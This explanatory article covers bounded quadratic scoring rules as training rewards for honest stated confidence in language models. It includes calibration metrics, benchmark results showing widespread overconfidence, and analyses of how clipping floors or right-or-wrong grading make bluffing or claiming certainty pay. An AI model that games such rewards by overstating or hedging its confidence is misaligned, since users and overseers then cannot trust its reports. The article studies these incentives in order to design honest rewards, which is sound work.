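# Bounded quadratic scoring rules as rewards for honest confidence in language models

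## Stated confidence, calibration and reward training

Language models tend to give right and wrong answers in the same fluent tone, so it helps to also ask them for the probability that an answer is correct. A scoring rule is a formula that scores this probability once we know whether the answer was correct. The bounded quadratic scoring rule gives a score between zero and one, which is higher the closer the probability was to the outcome. Researchers have begun to use such scores as rewards in training, so that models learn to state their real chance of being right.

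### What a stated confidence is

Suppose a model answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra and adds "70% confident". The model generates this figure as text, like the rest of its reply, so it need not match the model's chance of being correct. Judging the figure requires three quantities. The stated confidence, q, is the figure itself, here 0.7. The success probability, p, is the probability that the answer is correct, given what the model knows. The outcome, a, is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The report is honest when q = p. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) treats p as the subjective uncertainty of a predictor with limited information and computing power, since whether Canberra is the capital is already settled.

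The network also produces a different kind of probability, which it computes before each token for every token that could come next. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) writes the probability of a whole text as the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product measures how likely the model is to write that exact text, so "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" have different probabilities even though they are equally true. For models that reason before answering, Damani and colleagues found that the average probability of the answer's tokens was far too high as a measure of confidence. The model had usually settled on an answer while reasoning, so by the time it reached the answer line it was almost certain what to write, whether or not the answer was correct.

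### Calibration

It takes many answers to show whether 70% was the honest figure. Kalai and colleagues recall the statistician Philip Dawid's test for a weather forecaster, which checks whether it rained on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and does the same for every other figure. A language model is calibrated if it passes the same test, so that, for example, about 70% of the answers it labels 70% are correct. In symbols, Pr(a = 1 | q = x) = x for every level x that it uses.

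Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. Sort the answers into bins by stated confidence. In each bin, take the absolute gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. Ten answers are enough to see how it works:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Weight × gap |
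|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 40% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.16, but this figure depends on the choice of bins. With all ten answers in one bin, the average confidence is 72% and the accuracy is 60%, so the ECE drops to 0.12. It drops because the two underconfident answers offset some of the overconfidence.

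Suppose the same model instead labels all ten answers 60%. Six are correct, so the gap is zero and the model is perfectly calibrated. But the labels don't help anyone decide which answers to check, since the four wrong answers have the same label as the six right ones. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence before and after reasoning, reports AUROC as well as ECE. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant 60% scores 0.5, which is chance level, while the miscalibrated figures in the table score 0.625.

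The Brier score, the average of (q − a)², penalizes both miscalibration and failure to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and lower is better. The table's figures score 0.252, slightly worse than the 0.240 from an uninformative constant 60%. Miscalibration adds 0.027 to their score, while distinguishing between answers subtracts only 0.015. If the model had kept its three groups but labelled each with the share it actually got right, it would have scored 0.225, better than either. The bounded quadratic reward for each answer is one minus its squared error.

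None of this improves the answers themselves. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

### How well current models do

In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. They asked the models to state their confidence because providers often withhold token probabilities. The first author wrote the questions by hand, and the team keeps them private so that they stay out of training data. A quarter of the questions describe a physical scene (where is the marble after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it?), and another quarter are calculations in which a single rounding error leads to the wrong answer. The answers to the rest are either a particular word in a well-known book or something nobody could know without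 having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. For each question, the researchers asked for a letter and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100, and explained that 25 means a random guess among the four options.

A model that guessed at random and always said 25% would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models did worse than that. A selection of the results:

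| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues call Claude Opus 4.6 the best calibrated, by which they mean the lowest Brier score. On ECE, GPT-5 Standard is ahead by a hair, well within the variation between runs. The human row rests on one person with internet access and one minute per question, which is thin support for the suggestion that models now match people at this.

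Figures for the companies' newer models are mixed. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found that all eight models they ran on MMMU-Pro, a test that combines images and text, were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10.1 points, and the worst model's by 59.6. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that on a task of naming a text's author, Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly underconfident, stating 14.9% and getting 16.9% right, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% and got 5% right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%, which is close to the constant forecaster in the ten-answer example. In one condition, the 123 answers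 in that range had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, and 82.9% were correct.

Overconfidence was also severe in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. After an audit 87 remained, and the model solved 9. Their results allow the ECE to be worked out by hand:

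| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

Weighting the five gaps by the number of problems gives 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a flat 50% on every problem would have scored. But AUROC was 0.714, so the model tended to give higher confidence to the problems it went on to solve. The design limits what one can infer from these results. The model picked its own problems and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, so any tendency to overrate some problems would fully affect the results. It also predicted success before trying each problem, which is harder than judging an existing answer.

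Part of the miscalibration seems to arise when models report their confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares the confidence that reasoning models state with the output of a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity. The probe's probabilities matched the observed accuracy almost exactly and separated right from wrong answers better than the stated confidence did. If the network contains usable information about its own errors that is missing from the stated number, training on that number can draw on this information.

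### Training from a reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to the same question, which differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the network, raising the probability of the choices that led to high scores and lowering it for those that led to low scores. This repeats over thousands of questions. Damani and colleagues use a modified version of Group Relative Policy Optimization, an algorithm that judges each answer's score relative to the others in its group. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, training reinforces the first two and discourages the rest. If all four earn the same score, the rewards provide no training signal.

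A report is therefore "best" for the model only in the sense that it earns the highest reward on average, so training, if it works, moves the model towards it.

The score can come from an exact check. Damani and colleagues compare answers with the reference letter by letter on one set of questions, and on mathematics they use a program, *math-verify*, that tests whether two expressions are equivalent. Such checks take little compute and are hard to dispute, but they need a known answer and a predictable form. For example, a plain text comparison would reject 3/2 if the reference were 1.5.

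A later real-world event can also determine whether a model's answer was correct. If a model forecasts whether a central bank will cut interest rates next month, the bank's decision shows whether the forecast was right. The reward comes late, but it doesn't depend on how persuasively the model argued.

When answers can't be checked exactly against the truth, trained models called learned graders judge them instead. An answer matcher decides whether the model's reply means the same thing as a reference answer. A reward model, usually trained on people's preferences between replies, gives a graded score for how good a reply looks. A judge without a reference answer must decide from the question and the reply alone whether the reply is right. Its yes-or-no verdict can be wrong either way. Choi and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge other models' answers on MMMU-Pro in this way, and it accepted 40.2%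 of the wrong answers and rejected 15.6% of the right ones. Kalai and colleagues also cite cases in mathematics where model judges passed long but incorrect solutions.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing

The standard reward in this kind of training is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being correct therefore has an expected reward of p. If a model is asked for a stranger's birthday and names a date at random, its expected reward is about 1/365, which is still more than it would get for saying "I don't know".

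Kalai and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, generalize this to tests graded right or wrong. Whatever the correct answer is, some reply earns the point. Because there are finitely many possible replies, at least one must have a positive chance of earning it, whatever the test-taker believes. Abstaining has no chance of earning the point, so it is never optimal.

Kalai and colleagues criticize the benchmarks that companies use to compare and select models, because ranking by accuracy gives no credit for declining to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest, so o4-mini ranks higher by accuracy. When told in the prompt that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini stopped declining and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Kalai and colleagues also had GPT-5 answer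 each question twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. Wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, but accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the model lower. Only one of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave any credit for expressing doubt, and it gave very little.

When used for training, the same 1-or-0 reward has the further problem that it does not depend on the stated confidence q. A correct answer earns 1 whether it is labelled 20% or 99%, and a wrong answer earns 0 with either label, so the reward gives no incentive to move q towards p. One remedy is to penalize wrong answers, which makes abstaining worthwhile below some threshold of confidence. The quadratic reward goes further by scoring q itself.

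That raises two questions. People who train models usually want a reward that stays within fixed limits, which they can get, for example, by rescaling the score, capping it or setting negative scores to zero. Does the honest report still have the highest expected reward after such a change? The second question concerns a, the real outcome that determines the reward. Much of what people ask language models can't be checked exactly, and only a learned grader's verdict is available. If that verdict replaces the outcome, does the q with the highest expected reward still indicate how likely the answer is to be right?

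## Why the quadratic score makes honesty the best report

Both questions depend on how the rule works when nobody has altered it and the real outcome is known. The bounded quadratic reward is

S(q, a) = 1 − (q − a)²

A correct answer (a = 1) scores 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one (a = 0) scores 1 − q². If the model states 90% confidence, it scores 0.99 when it is right and 0.19 when it is wrong. If it states 60%, it scores 0.84 when right and 0.64 when wrong. Stating a higher confidence raises the score for a correct answer and lowers it for a wrong one, so the best confidence to state depends on how likely the answer is to be correct.

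### The expected score

The answer is correct with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p. The expected score is therefore

E = p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²]

The two probabilities sum to 1, which leaves

E = 1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

Multiplying out the squares produces a term pq² and a term −pq², which cancel:

E = 1 − (q² − 2pq + p)

Since q² − 2pq equals (q − p)² − p², the bracket is (q − p)² + p − p², and so

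E = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term contains q. It is zero when q = p and otherwise lowers the expected score by the squared distance between q and p, so the honest report is the only one that maximizes the score. The term p(1 − p) is the loss due to uncertainty, which applies even to an honest report. It is largest at p = 0.5, where an honest report scores 0.75, and zero when p is 0 or 1. An answer that is certain to be wrong therefore scores the full 1 if it is reported with 0% confidence, which is why training schemes usually add a separate reward for correctness.

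Squaring the error is essential. Consider the linear rule 1 − |q − a|, which uses the plain distance instead. For p = 0.7, the expected scores are:

| Stated confidence | Quadratic rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Under the linear rule, a correct answer earns q and a wrong one earns 1 − q, so the expected score is 1 − p + (2p − 1)q. This is a straight line in q, so the best report is 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below one half. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that the corresponding rule for continuous quantities, though intuitively appealing, leads forecasters to exaggerate whatever they think most likely.

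### Proper and strictly proper rules

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. The quadratic rule is strictly proper. A rule that always gives 1 is proper but not strictly proper, because every report scores the same. The zero-one rule is a less trivial example. It gives 1 if the model rated the actual outcome more likely than not, and 0 otherwise. At p = 0.7, any stated confidence above 0.5 earns 0.7 on average, so the model does as well by reporting 0.99 as by honestly reporting 0.7.

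The definition concerns the average score, so Border, in *Convexity and incentive design*, assumes a forecaster who cares only about that average. This assumption suits reinforcement learning better than it suits people, who often accept a lower average to avoid a very bad result.

The quadratic rule comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would stop forecasters from "hedging", or forecasting something other than what they expected in order to score better. He added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his penalty is twice (q − a)² and runs from 0 to 2. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster's penalty was 0.19. Forecasting 30% every time would have given a penalty of 0.42, and forecasting 20% every time would have given 0.44. On the bounded scale, these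 three penalties become scores of 0.905, 0.79 and 0.78. The last two scores differ by 0.01, which is the square of the 0.1 difference between 30% and 20%.

Brier is usually credited with the first strictly proper rule, though Border finds his argument hard to follow. Brier gives the best constant forecast and argues informally that forecasters can't gain by claiming certainty they lack.

### Every proper rule comes from a convex curve

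Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest report. For the quadratic rule, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), which falls from 1 at p = 0 to 0.75 at p = 0.5, then rises back to 1 at p = 1. This curve is strictly convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points lies above the curve everywhere except at those two points.

If the report stays at q = 0.9 while p varies, the expected score is 0.99p + 0.19(1 − p), a straight line. The line touches the curve G at p = 0.9, where the report is honest and both equal 0.91, and lies below it everywhere else. At p = 0.7, the line is at 0.75 and the curve at 0.79, as in the table above. The line is therefore the tangent to G at p = 0.9. Its values at p = 0 and p = 1, 0.19 and 0.99, are the scores for a wrong and a correct answer.

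This gives a recipe for making proper rules. Choose a convex curve G, draw its tangent at the stated confidence, and pay the heights at the two ends. With G′(q) for the slope of the curve at q, the payments are

S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)

S(q, 0) = G(q) − qG′(q)

For the quadratic rule, the slope is 2q − 1, and the formulas give 1 − (1 − q)² and 1 − q². A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so no other report has a higher expected score than the honest one. If the curve is strictly convex, the honest report has a strictly higher expected score than any other. Where the curve has a kink, any line that touches it there without crossing it can serve as the tangent. The zero-one rule is not strictly proper because it comes from a V-shaped curve, whose two arms are straight.

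The recipe also produces every proper rule, apart from some with infinite scores. For each possible report, the expected score plotted against p is a straight line. Under a proper rule, the honest report earns the highest expected score at every p, so its expected score follows the upper edge of these lines, which is always convex.

The computer scientist John McCarthy published this result for a finite number of outcomes in 1956, in "Measures of the value of information". McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had put the paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy*. Border says the paper contained no proof and credits Hendrickson and Buehler (1971) with a full one, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*. Leonard Savage gave the tangent form used here in a 1971 paper on eliciting personal probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery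 (2007) made Savage's version rigorous and extended the theorem to general outcomes.

Under most proper rules, reporting 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7 lowers the expected score by a different amount than reporting 0.7 when the true probability is 0.9. Gneiting and Raftery report Savage's result that, for two outcomes, swapping the reported probability q and the true probability p can leave this loss unchanged only if the loss is proportional to (q − p)², as it is under the quadratic rule.

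### Changes that never affect honesty

Suppose a developer multiplies the score by a positive constant c and adds an amount k(a) that depends on the outcome but not on the report. The new expected score is

cE + pk(1) + (1 − p)k(0)

The added terms don't contain q, and multiplying by c scales the differences between reports without changing their order. The best report is still p, and reporting q instead lowers the expected reward by c(q − p)². *The geometry of proper scoring rules* calls two rules related in this way equivalent. The bounded reward is equivalent to Brier's penalty with its sign reversed. It is also equivalent to the calibration term that Damani and colleagues use, −(q − a)², which is exactly 1 lower than the bounded reward. The sum of two proper rules is also proper.

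The amount k(a) doesn't affect the best confidence for a given answer, but it can still affect which answer is best to give, since a different answer has a different p.

A multiplier that depends on the outcome changes the best report. For example, if a developer doubles the squared error only for wrong answers, the best report becomes p/(p + 2(1 − p)), so a model with p = 0.7 does best by reporting about 0.54. Clipping changes only some scores, so it needs a separate analysis.

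Some common adjustments for difficulty contain such a multiplier. Meteorologists' skill scores, for example, divide the forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible. For a single answer with a reference forecast of 30%, the largest possible improvement is 0.49 if the answer is correct and 0.09 if it is wrong, so the division magnifies errors on wrong answers more than five times as much as errors on correct ones. A model with p = 0.7 would then do best by stating 0.3. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper for this kind of reason. They cite the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who showed in 1973 that for skill scores based on the Brier score, the gain from misreporting shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

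### Quadratic, logarithmic and spherical rules

The logarithmic rule gives the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the outcome that occurred. The spherical rule divides that probability by the length of the vector (q, 1 − q). Both are strictly proper. Damani and colleagues list them with the quadratic rule and write them as losses, but the table shows them as rewards.

| | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Spherical |
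|---|---|---|---|
| Score if correct | 1 − (1 − q)² | ln q | q / √(q² + (1 − q)²) |
| Score if wrong | 1 − q² | ln(1 − q) | (1 − q) / √(q² + (1 − q)²) |
| Range | 0 to 1 | −∞ to 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Cost of saying 0.8 when p = 0.7 | 0.0100 | 0.0282 | 0.0097 |
| Cost of saying 0.99 when p = 0.9 | 0.0081 | 0.1445 | 0.0046 |
| Score if wrong at 90% | 0.19 | −2.30 | 0.11 |
| Score if wrong at 99% | 0.02 | −4.61 | 0.01 |

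Because rescaling is harmless, the ratio between two entries in a column is more informative than the size of either one. Under the quadratic rule, reporting 0.99 when the honest confidence is 0.9 reduces the expected score about 0.8 times as much as reporting 0.8 when it is 0.7. The ratio is about 5 under the logarithmic rule and about 0.5 under the spherical rule.

A theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, explains the difference. It concerns a user who relies on an answer only if the stated confidence is above some threshold t. The user loses t by relying on a wrong answer and 1 − t by passing over a right one, so relying on the answer is worthwhile exactly when p is above t. Under mild conditions, the points lost under any proper rule are a weighted total of these losses over all thresholds. The quadratic rule weights every threshold equally. The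 logarithmic rule weights them by 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1, so it gives far more weight to users who need near-certainty.

The logarithmic penalty for confident errors has no limit. If the answer is wrong, raising the stated confidence from 99% to 99.9% lowers the score by another 2.3, and stating 100% gives a score of minus infinity. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, met this problem while building an app that trains people to judge their own certainty. With unbounded scores, one terrible prediction can outweigh all of a person's other predictions, and it takes many more predictions to see who is better. An unbounded reward averaged over a batch of answers has the same weakness. The quadratic rule limits the problem by capping the penalty for any single answer at 1.

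The quadratic rule gives only a weak incentive for honesty at the extremes of confidence. A model that is right 99% of the time but says 100% scores only 0.0001 worse per answer, on average, than if it had said 99%. This is a serious drawback for a deployment that depends on telling one error in a hundred from one in ten thousand.

### The weak signal near the truth

The incentive is also weak close to the honest report, because the loss in expected reward is the square of the error. An error of 0.1 lowers the expected reward by 0.01, and an error of 0.05 lowers it by 0.0025. The reward for a single answer, however, varies widely. At p = 0.7, an honest label receives 0.91 if the answer is right and 0.51 if it is wrong, while a label of 80% receives 0.96 or 0.36. The exaggerated label is therefore better by 0.05 in seven cases out of ten and worse by 0.15 in the other three.

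On a single question, the reward never favours a moderate stated confidence. If several replies contain the same correct answer, the one with the highest stated confidence earns the most. Training pushes confidence up on questions the model gets right and down on those it gets wrong, and the pushes balance when the stated confidence is honest. At a stated confidence of q, the slope of the score gives an upward push of 2(1 − q) for each right answer and a downward push of 2q for each wrong one. If a model can't tell ten questions apart and gets seven of them right, then at a stated confidence of 0.7 the upward pushes add up to 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 and the downward ones to 3 × 1.4 = 4.2. At 0.8 they add up to 2.8 and 4.8, so training lowers the stated confidence.

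It takes many answers for this balance to show through the noise. Suppose someone scores each answer under both the honest label and the exaggerated one. The average difference reaches twice its standard error after about

16p(1 − p)/(q − p)²

answers. For 0.8 against 0.7 this is 336 answers, and for 0.75 against 0.7 it is 1,344. If the two labels go with different sets of answers, luck in which answers are correct adds further noise, and each label needs about 4,400 answers. By contrast, a model that says 100% and is right half the time needs only 16 under the paired comparison. One should therefore expect training to remove gross overconfidence early and the last few percentage points slowly, if at all.

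A larger multiplier on the reward doesn't make the difference easier to detect, because it magnifies the noise equally. Switching from the quadratic rule to the logarithmic rule only reduces the number of answers needed from 336 to 308, and for very small errors, all proper rules with a smooth, strictly convex curve need the same number. The logarithmic rule helps more near certainty, where it distinguishes a reported 0.99 from a true 0.9 after about 99 answers, compared with 178 for the quadratic rule.

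### Calibration and resolution

The expected-score formula also applies to answers that already have scores. Take all answers with the same label x, and let f be the share of them that are correct. Their average score is 1 − f(1 − f) − (x − f)², the earlier formula with f in place of p. Averaging over all the labels, and separating the overall accuracy from the differences between groups, gives

average score = 1 − uncertainty + resolution − miscalibration

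Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it measures how well the labels sort right answers from wrong ones. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between label and accuracy. The 0.027 and 0.015 given earlier for the ten example answers, whose overall accuracy is 0.6, come from this calculation:

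| Label | Answers | Share correct | (label − share)² | (share − 0.6)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 0.75 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| 70% | 4 | 0.50 | 0.0400 | 0.0100 |
| 40% | 2 | 0.50 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Weighted average | | 0.60 | 0.027 | 0.015 |

Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the average score is 1 − 0.24 + 0.015 − 0.027 = 0.748.

The same split applies to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's predictions about open conjectures, which had a Brier score of 0.351. With the stated probabilities grouped into five bins, uncertainty contributes 0.093 and miscalibration 0.267, while resolution subtracts 0.010. (The remaining 0.001 comes from rounding and differences within the bins.) Most of the loss therefore came from miscalibration. Replacing each stated probability with the success rate of its bin would have lowered the Brier score to about 0.08, although nobody knew those rates in advance.

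As Brier noted, the most useful forecasts lie near 0% or 100%, and the quadratic score rewards a model for making them when they are honest. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence, and is right that often, earns 0.76 on average. If it learns to distinguish the half of the questions it gets right 90% of the time from the half it gets right 30% of the time, honest confidence earns 0.91 on the first half and 0.79 on the second, or 0.85 on average. Its accuracy is still 60%, and the gain of 0.09 comes entirely from resolution.

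## Caps and the zero floor

The honest report is best under the quadratic rule because raising the stated confidence loses as much on wrong answers as it gains on right ones exactly when q = p. A developer who wants to keep the reward within fixed limits can easily upset this balance, because "bounding" can mean three different operations. Rescaling shrinks and shifts the whole rule until it fits between the limits. Clipping replaces every score beyond a limit with that limit. Restricting the reports limits which confidence levels the model may state, without changing the scores.

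### Rescaling

Rescaling a rule means subtracting its lowest possible score and dividing by the distance between its lowest and highest scores. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) uses this step to convert any fixed range of payments to the range from 0 to 1. The honest report stays best because the step only adds a constant and multiplies by a positive constant. For example, 1 − 1.5(q − a)² runs from −0.5 to 1. Adding 0.5 and dividing by 1.5 gives 1 − (q − a)², which is the bounded quadratic reward S.

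S ranges from 0 to 1, so adding a floor at 0 or a cap at 1 changes nothing. S reaches 0 only when the model states 100% confidence in a wrong answer or 0% in a right one.

### A floor that binds

Suppose a developer multiplies the squared error by some k above 1, perhaps to give confidence more weight against a reward for correct answers, and then sets negative scores to zero:

R = max(0, 1 − k(q − a)²)

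If the developer rewards only the part of S above some baseline b, the result is the same rule up to a constant factor, with k = 1/(1 − b). For example, a baseline of 0.75, the score for always reporting 50% confidence, gives k = 4.

Only three reports can be best under this rule. Among the reports whose scores the floor leaves unchanged, the honest one wins as before. If a report is so high that the floor replaces its score for a wrong answer, only the score for a right answer still depends on q, and it rises all the way to q = 1. By the same argument, 0% is the best of the very low reports. The expected scores of the three candidates are

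honest: 1 − kp(1 − p)

100%: p

0%: 1 − p

Reporting honestly beats reporting 100% by (1 − p)(1 − kp), which is positive only if p is below 1/k. It beats reporting 0% by p(1 − k(1 − p)), which is positive only if p is above 1 − 1/k. The model therefore does best to report honestly when p is between 1 − 1/k and 1/k, and to claim certainty one way or the other when p is outside that range.

| k | Beliefs for which honesty is best | Honest score at p = 0.7 | Score for claiming 100% |
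|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 0.790 | 0.70 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 to 0.91 | 0.769 | 0.70 |
| 1.25 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.738 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.685 | 0.70 |
| 1.75 | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.633 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.50 only, in a tie | 0.580 | 0.70 |

Above k = 2, honesty is best only for a model that is already certain.

With k = 1.5 and p = 0.7, the honest report earns 0.865 when the answer is right and 0.265 when it is wrong, or 0.685 on average. Without the floor, claiming 100% would earn 1 when the answer is right and −0.5 when it is wrong, or 0.55 on average. The floor raises the −0.5 to 0, which lifts the average to 0.70.

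The effect on training would depend on the model's initial stated confidence. In this example, the expected score falls from 0.685 at a stated confidence of 70% to about 0.665 at 82%, then rises to 0.70 at 100%. Above 82%, every wrong answer scores zero whatever the stated confidence, so raising the confidence increases the score on right answers without lowering it on wrong ones. A model that starts near 70% might stay there, but one that labels almost everything between 90% and 100%, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the question-answering audit, would start in the range where the expected score rises with confidence all the way to 100%.

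A similar problem arises when a low report earns no score. York, Dahleh and Parkes (2021), in *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment*, consider a lender who asks people how likely an acquaintance is to repay a loan. In their example, the lender makes the loan only if the stated probability is above 60%, and can observe repayment and pay the score, 1 − 2(q − a)², only if the loan is made. They call this a truncated quadratic rule. Someone who believes 50% earns nothing by saying so, but by reporting just over 60% earns 0.68 if the borrower repays and 0.28 otherwise, or 0.48 on average. As one remedy, York and colleagues consider paying 0.52, the expected score of an honest 60%, for every report too low to lead to a loan. A training scheme that scored confidence only on answers labelled above some threshold would have the same flaw and could use the same remedy.

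### A cap that binds

A cap has the opposite effect. Suppose the developer replaces every score above 0.96 with 0.96. A right answer reaches the cap at a stated confidence of 80%, so a higher figure earns nothing more when the answer is right and still costs more when it is wrong. For a model with p = 0.9, the expected scores are:

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score |
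|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.900 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.883 |
| 100% | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.864 |

A model whose belief is between 0.8 and 1 does best to report 80%, though one that is certain of its answer does equally well with any figure from 80% up. A model whose belief is below 0.2 does best to report 20%.

Beliefs between 0.2 and 0.8 are still best reported honestly, because honest reports in this range score below the cap and a cap never raises the score of a dishonest report. A floor does raise the scores of confident errors, which can give a dishonest report the highest expected score. A binding floor on the quadratic score therefore pushes reports towards 0% and 100%, while a binding cap keeps them away from those extremes.

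A cap at 1 − d² limits the best reports to the range from d to 1 − d. Even with a cap at 0.99, a model that is right 99% of the time does best by reporting 90%. With a cap at 0.75, a report of 50% earns the maximum whatever the outcome, so the model has no incentive to reveal its confidence.

### Restricting the allowed reports

The cap at 0.96 produces the same reports as a rule that forbids figures below 20% or above 80%. Under the quadratic rule, the expected loss is the squared distance between q and p, so the best report is the allowed value nearest to p. If a model may state only whole percentages, rounding raises its expected loss by at most 0.000025.

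Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) generalise this to any finite list of allowed values in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Under mild assumptions, the best report is the nearest allowed value above or below p, though not necessarily the closer of the two. If the model may state 90% or 100% and p is 0.97, the best report is 100% under the quadratic rule but 90% under the logarithmic rule, because a wrong answer labelled 100% then scores minus infinity.

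Restricting the stated confidence can also make a steep rule safe. With k = 1.5, the floor changes no score while the stated confidence is between about 18% and 82%. If the developer forbids reports outside that range, the model with p = 0.7 again does best by reporting 70%. The rule then penalizes errors within the range 1.5 times as heavily as S does, but the model can no longer report a belief of 85% differently from one of 99%.

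The logarithmic rule has an infinite range, so no rescaling can fit it between 0 and 1. A developer can truncate it by restricting reports to, say, between 1% and 99%. The lowest score is then ln 0.01, or −4.61, and honesty is still best for any probability within those limits. Outside them, the nearest limit is best, so a model with p = 0.995, for example, should report 99%. The developer can then safely rescale the scores to between 0 and 1.

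Another way is to allow every report and put a floor of −4.61 under the score. A false claim of certainty then loses 4.61 points instead of an infinite number. For a model with p = 0.98, claiming 100% loses 0.02 × 4.61 = 0.092 points on average, while the honest report loses 0.098. Above about 97.3%, the model does best to claim certainty. Tan and colleagues mention a clipped log-loss reward for language models in a paper by Bani-Harouni and co-authors. The effect of such a reward depends on whether the clipping applies to the confidence before scoring or to the score afterwards. If confidence is clipped at 99%, a model that reports 99% or more gets ln 0.99 when right and −4.61 when wrong. All reports in that range earn the same, so the honest report remains one of the best.

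### A floor that protects honest sellers from noise

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM eBay*, propose a floor for a different reason. They design a marketplace for fine-tuned language models, where a buyer saves computation by starting from a model whose writing style is close to the one the buyer needs. Each seller describes the model's style as a vector r, a list of numbers. The platform has the model write text in response to hidden prompts and computes a vector y from that text. The seller then receives, for each sale,

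price × [1 + λ max(2r·y − |r|², −δ)]

λ sets how strongly the score affects the reward, and −δ is the floor. If r is a single probability q and y is an outcome a, the score 2qa − q² equals S + a − 1. The difference, a − 1, depends only on the outcome, so honest reporting maximizes the expected value of both scores.

The measured vector is noisy because the platform uses a limited number of prompts and the model's output is partly random, so an honest seller could get a very low score through bad luck. With λ = 0.6 and δ = 0.2, the score can reduce the payment by at most 12% of the price, so a seller whose price is at least 1.14 times the cost of a sale never loses money.

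To see what the floor does to honesty, let η(r) be the amount by which it raises the expected score of report r. Shen and colleagues prove that the true vector v beats another report r by at least

|r − v|² − η(v) − η(r)

If the floor adds no more than some small amount to any report near the truth, the honest report scores within twice that amount of the best such report. The proof gives a stronger bound, without the term η(v), so any incentive to misreport comes entirely from what the floor adds to the dishonest report.

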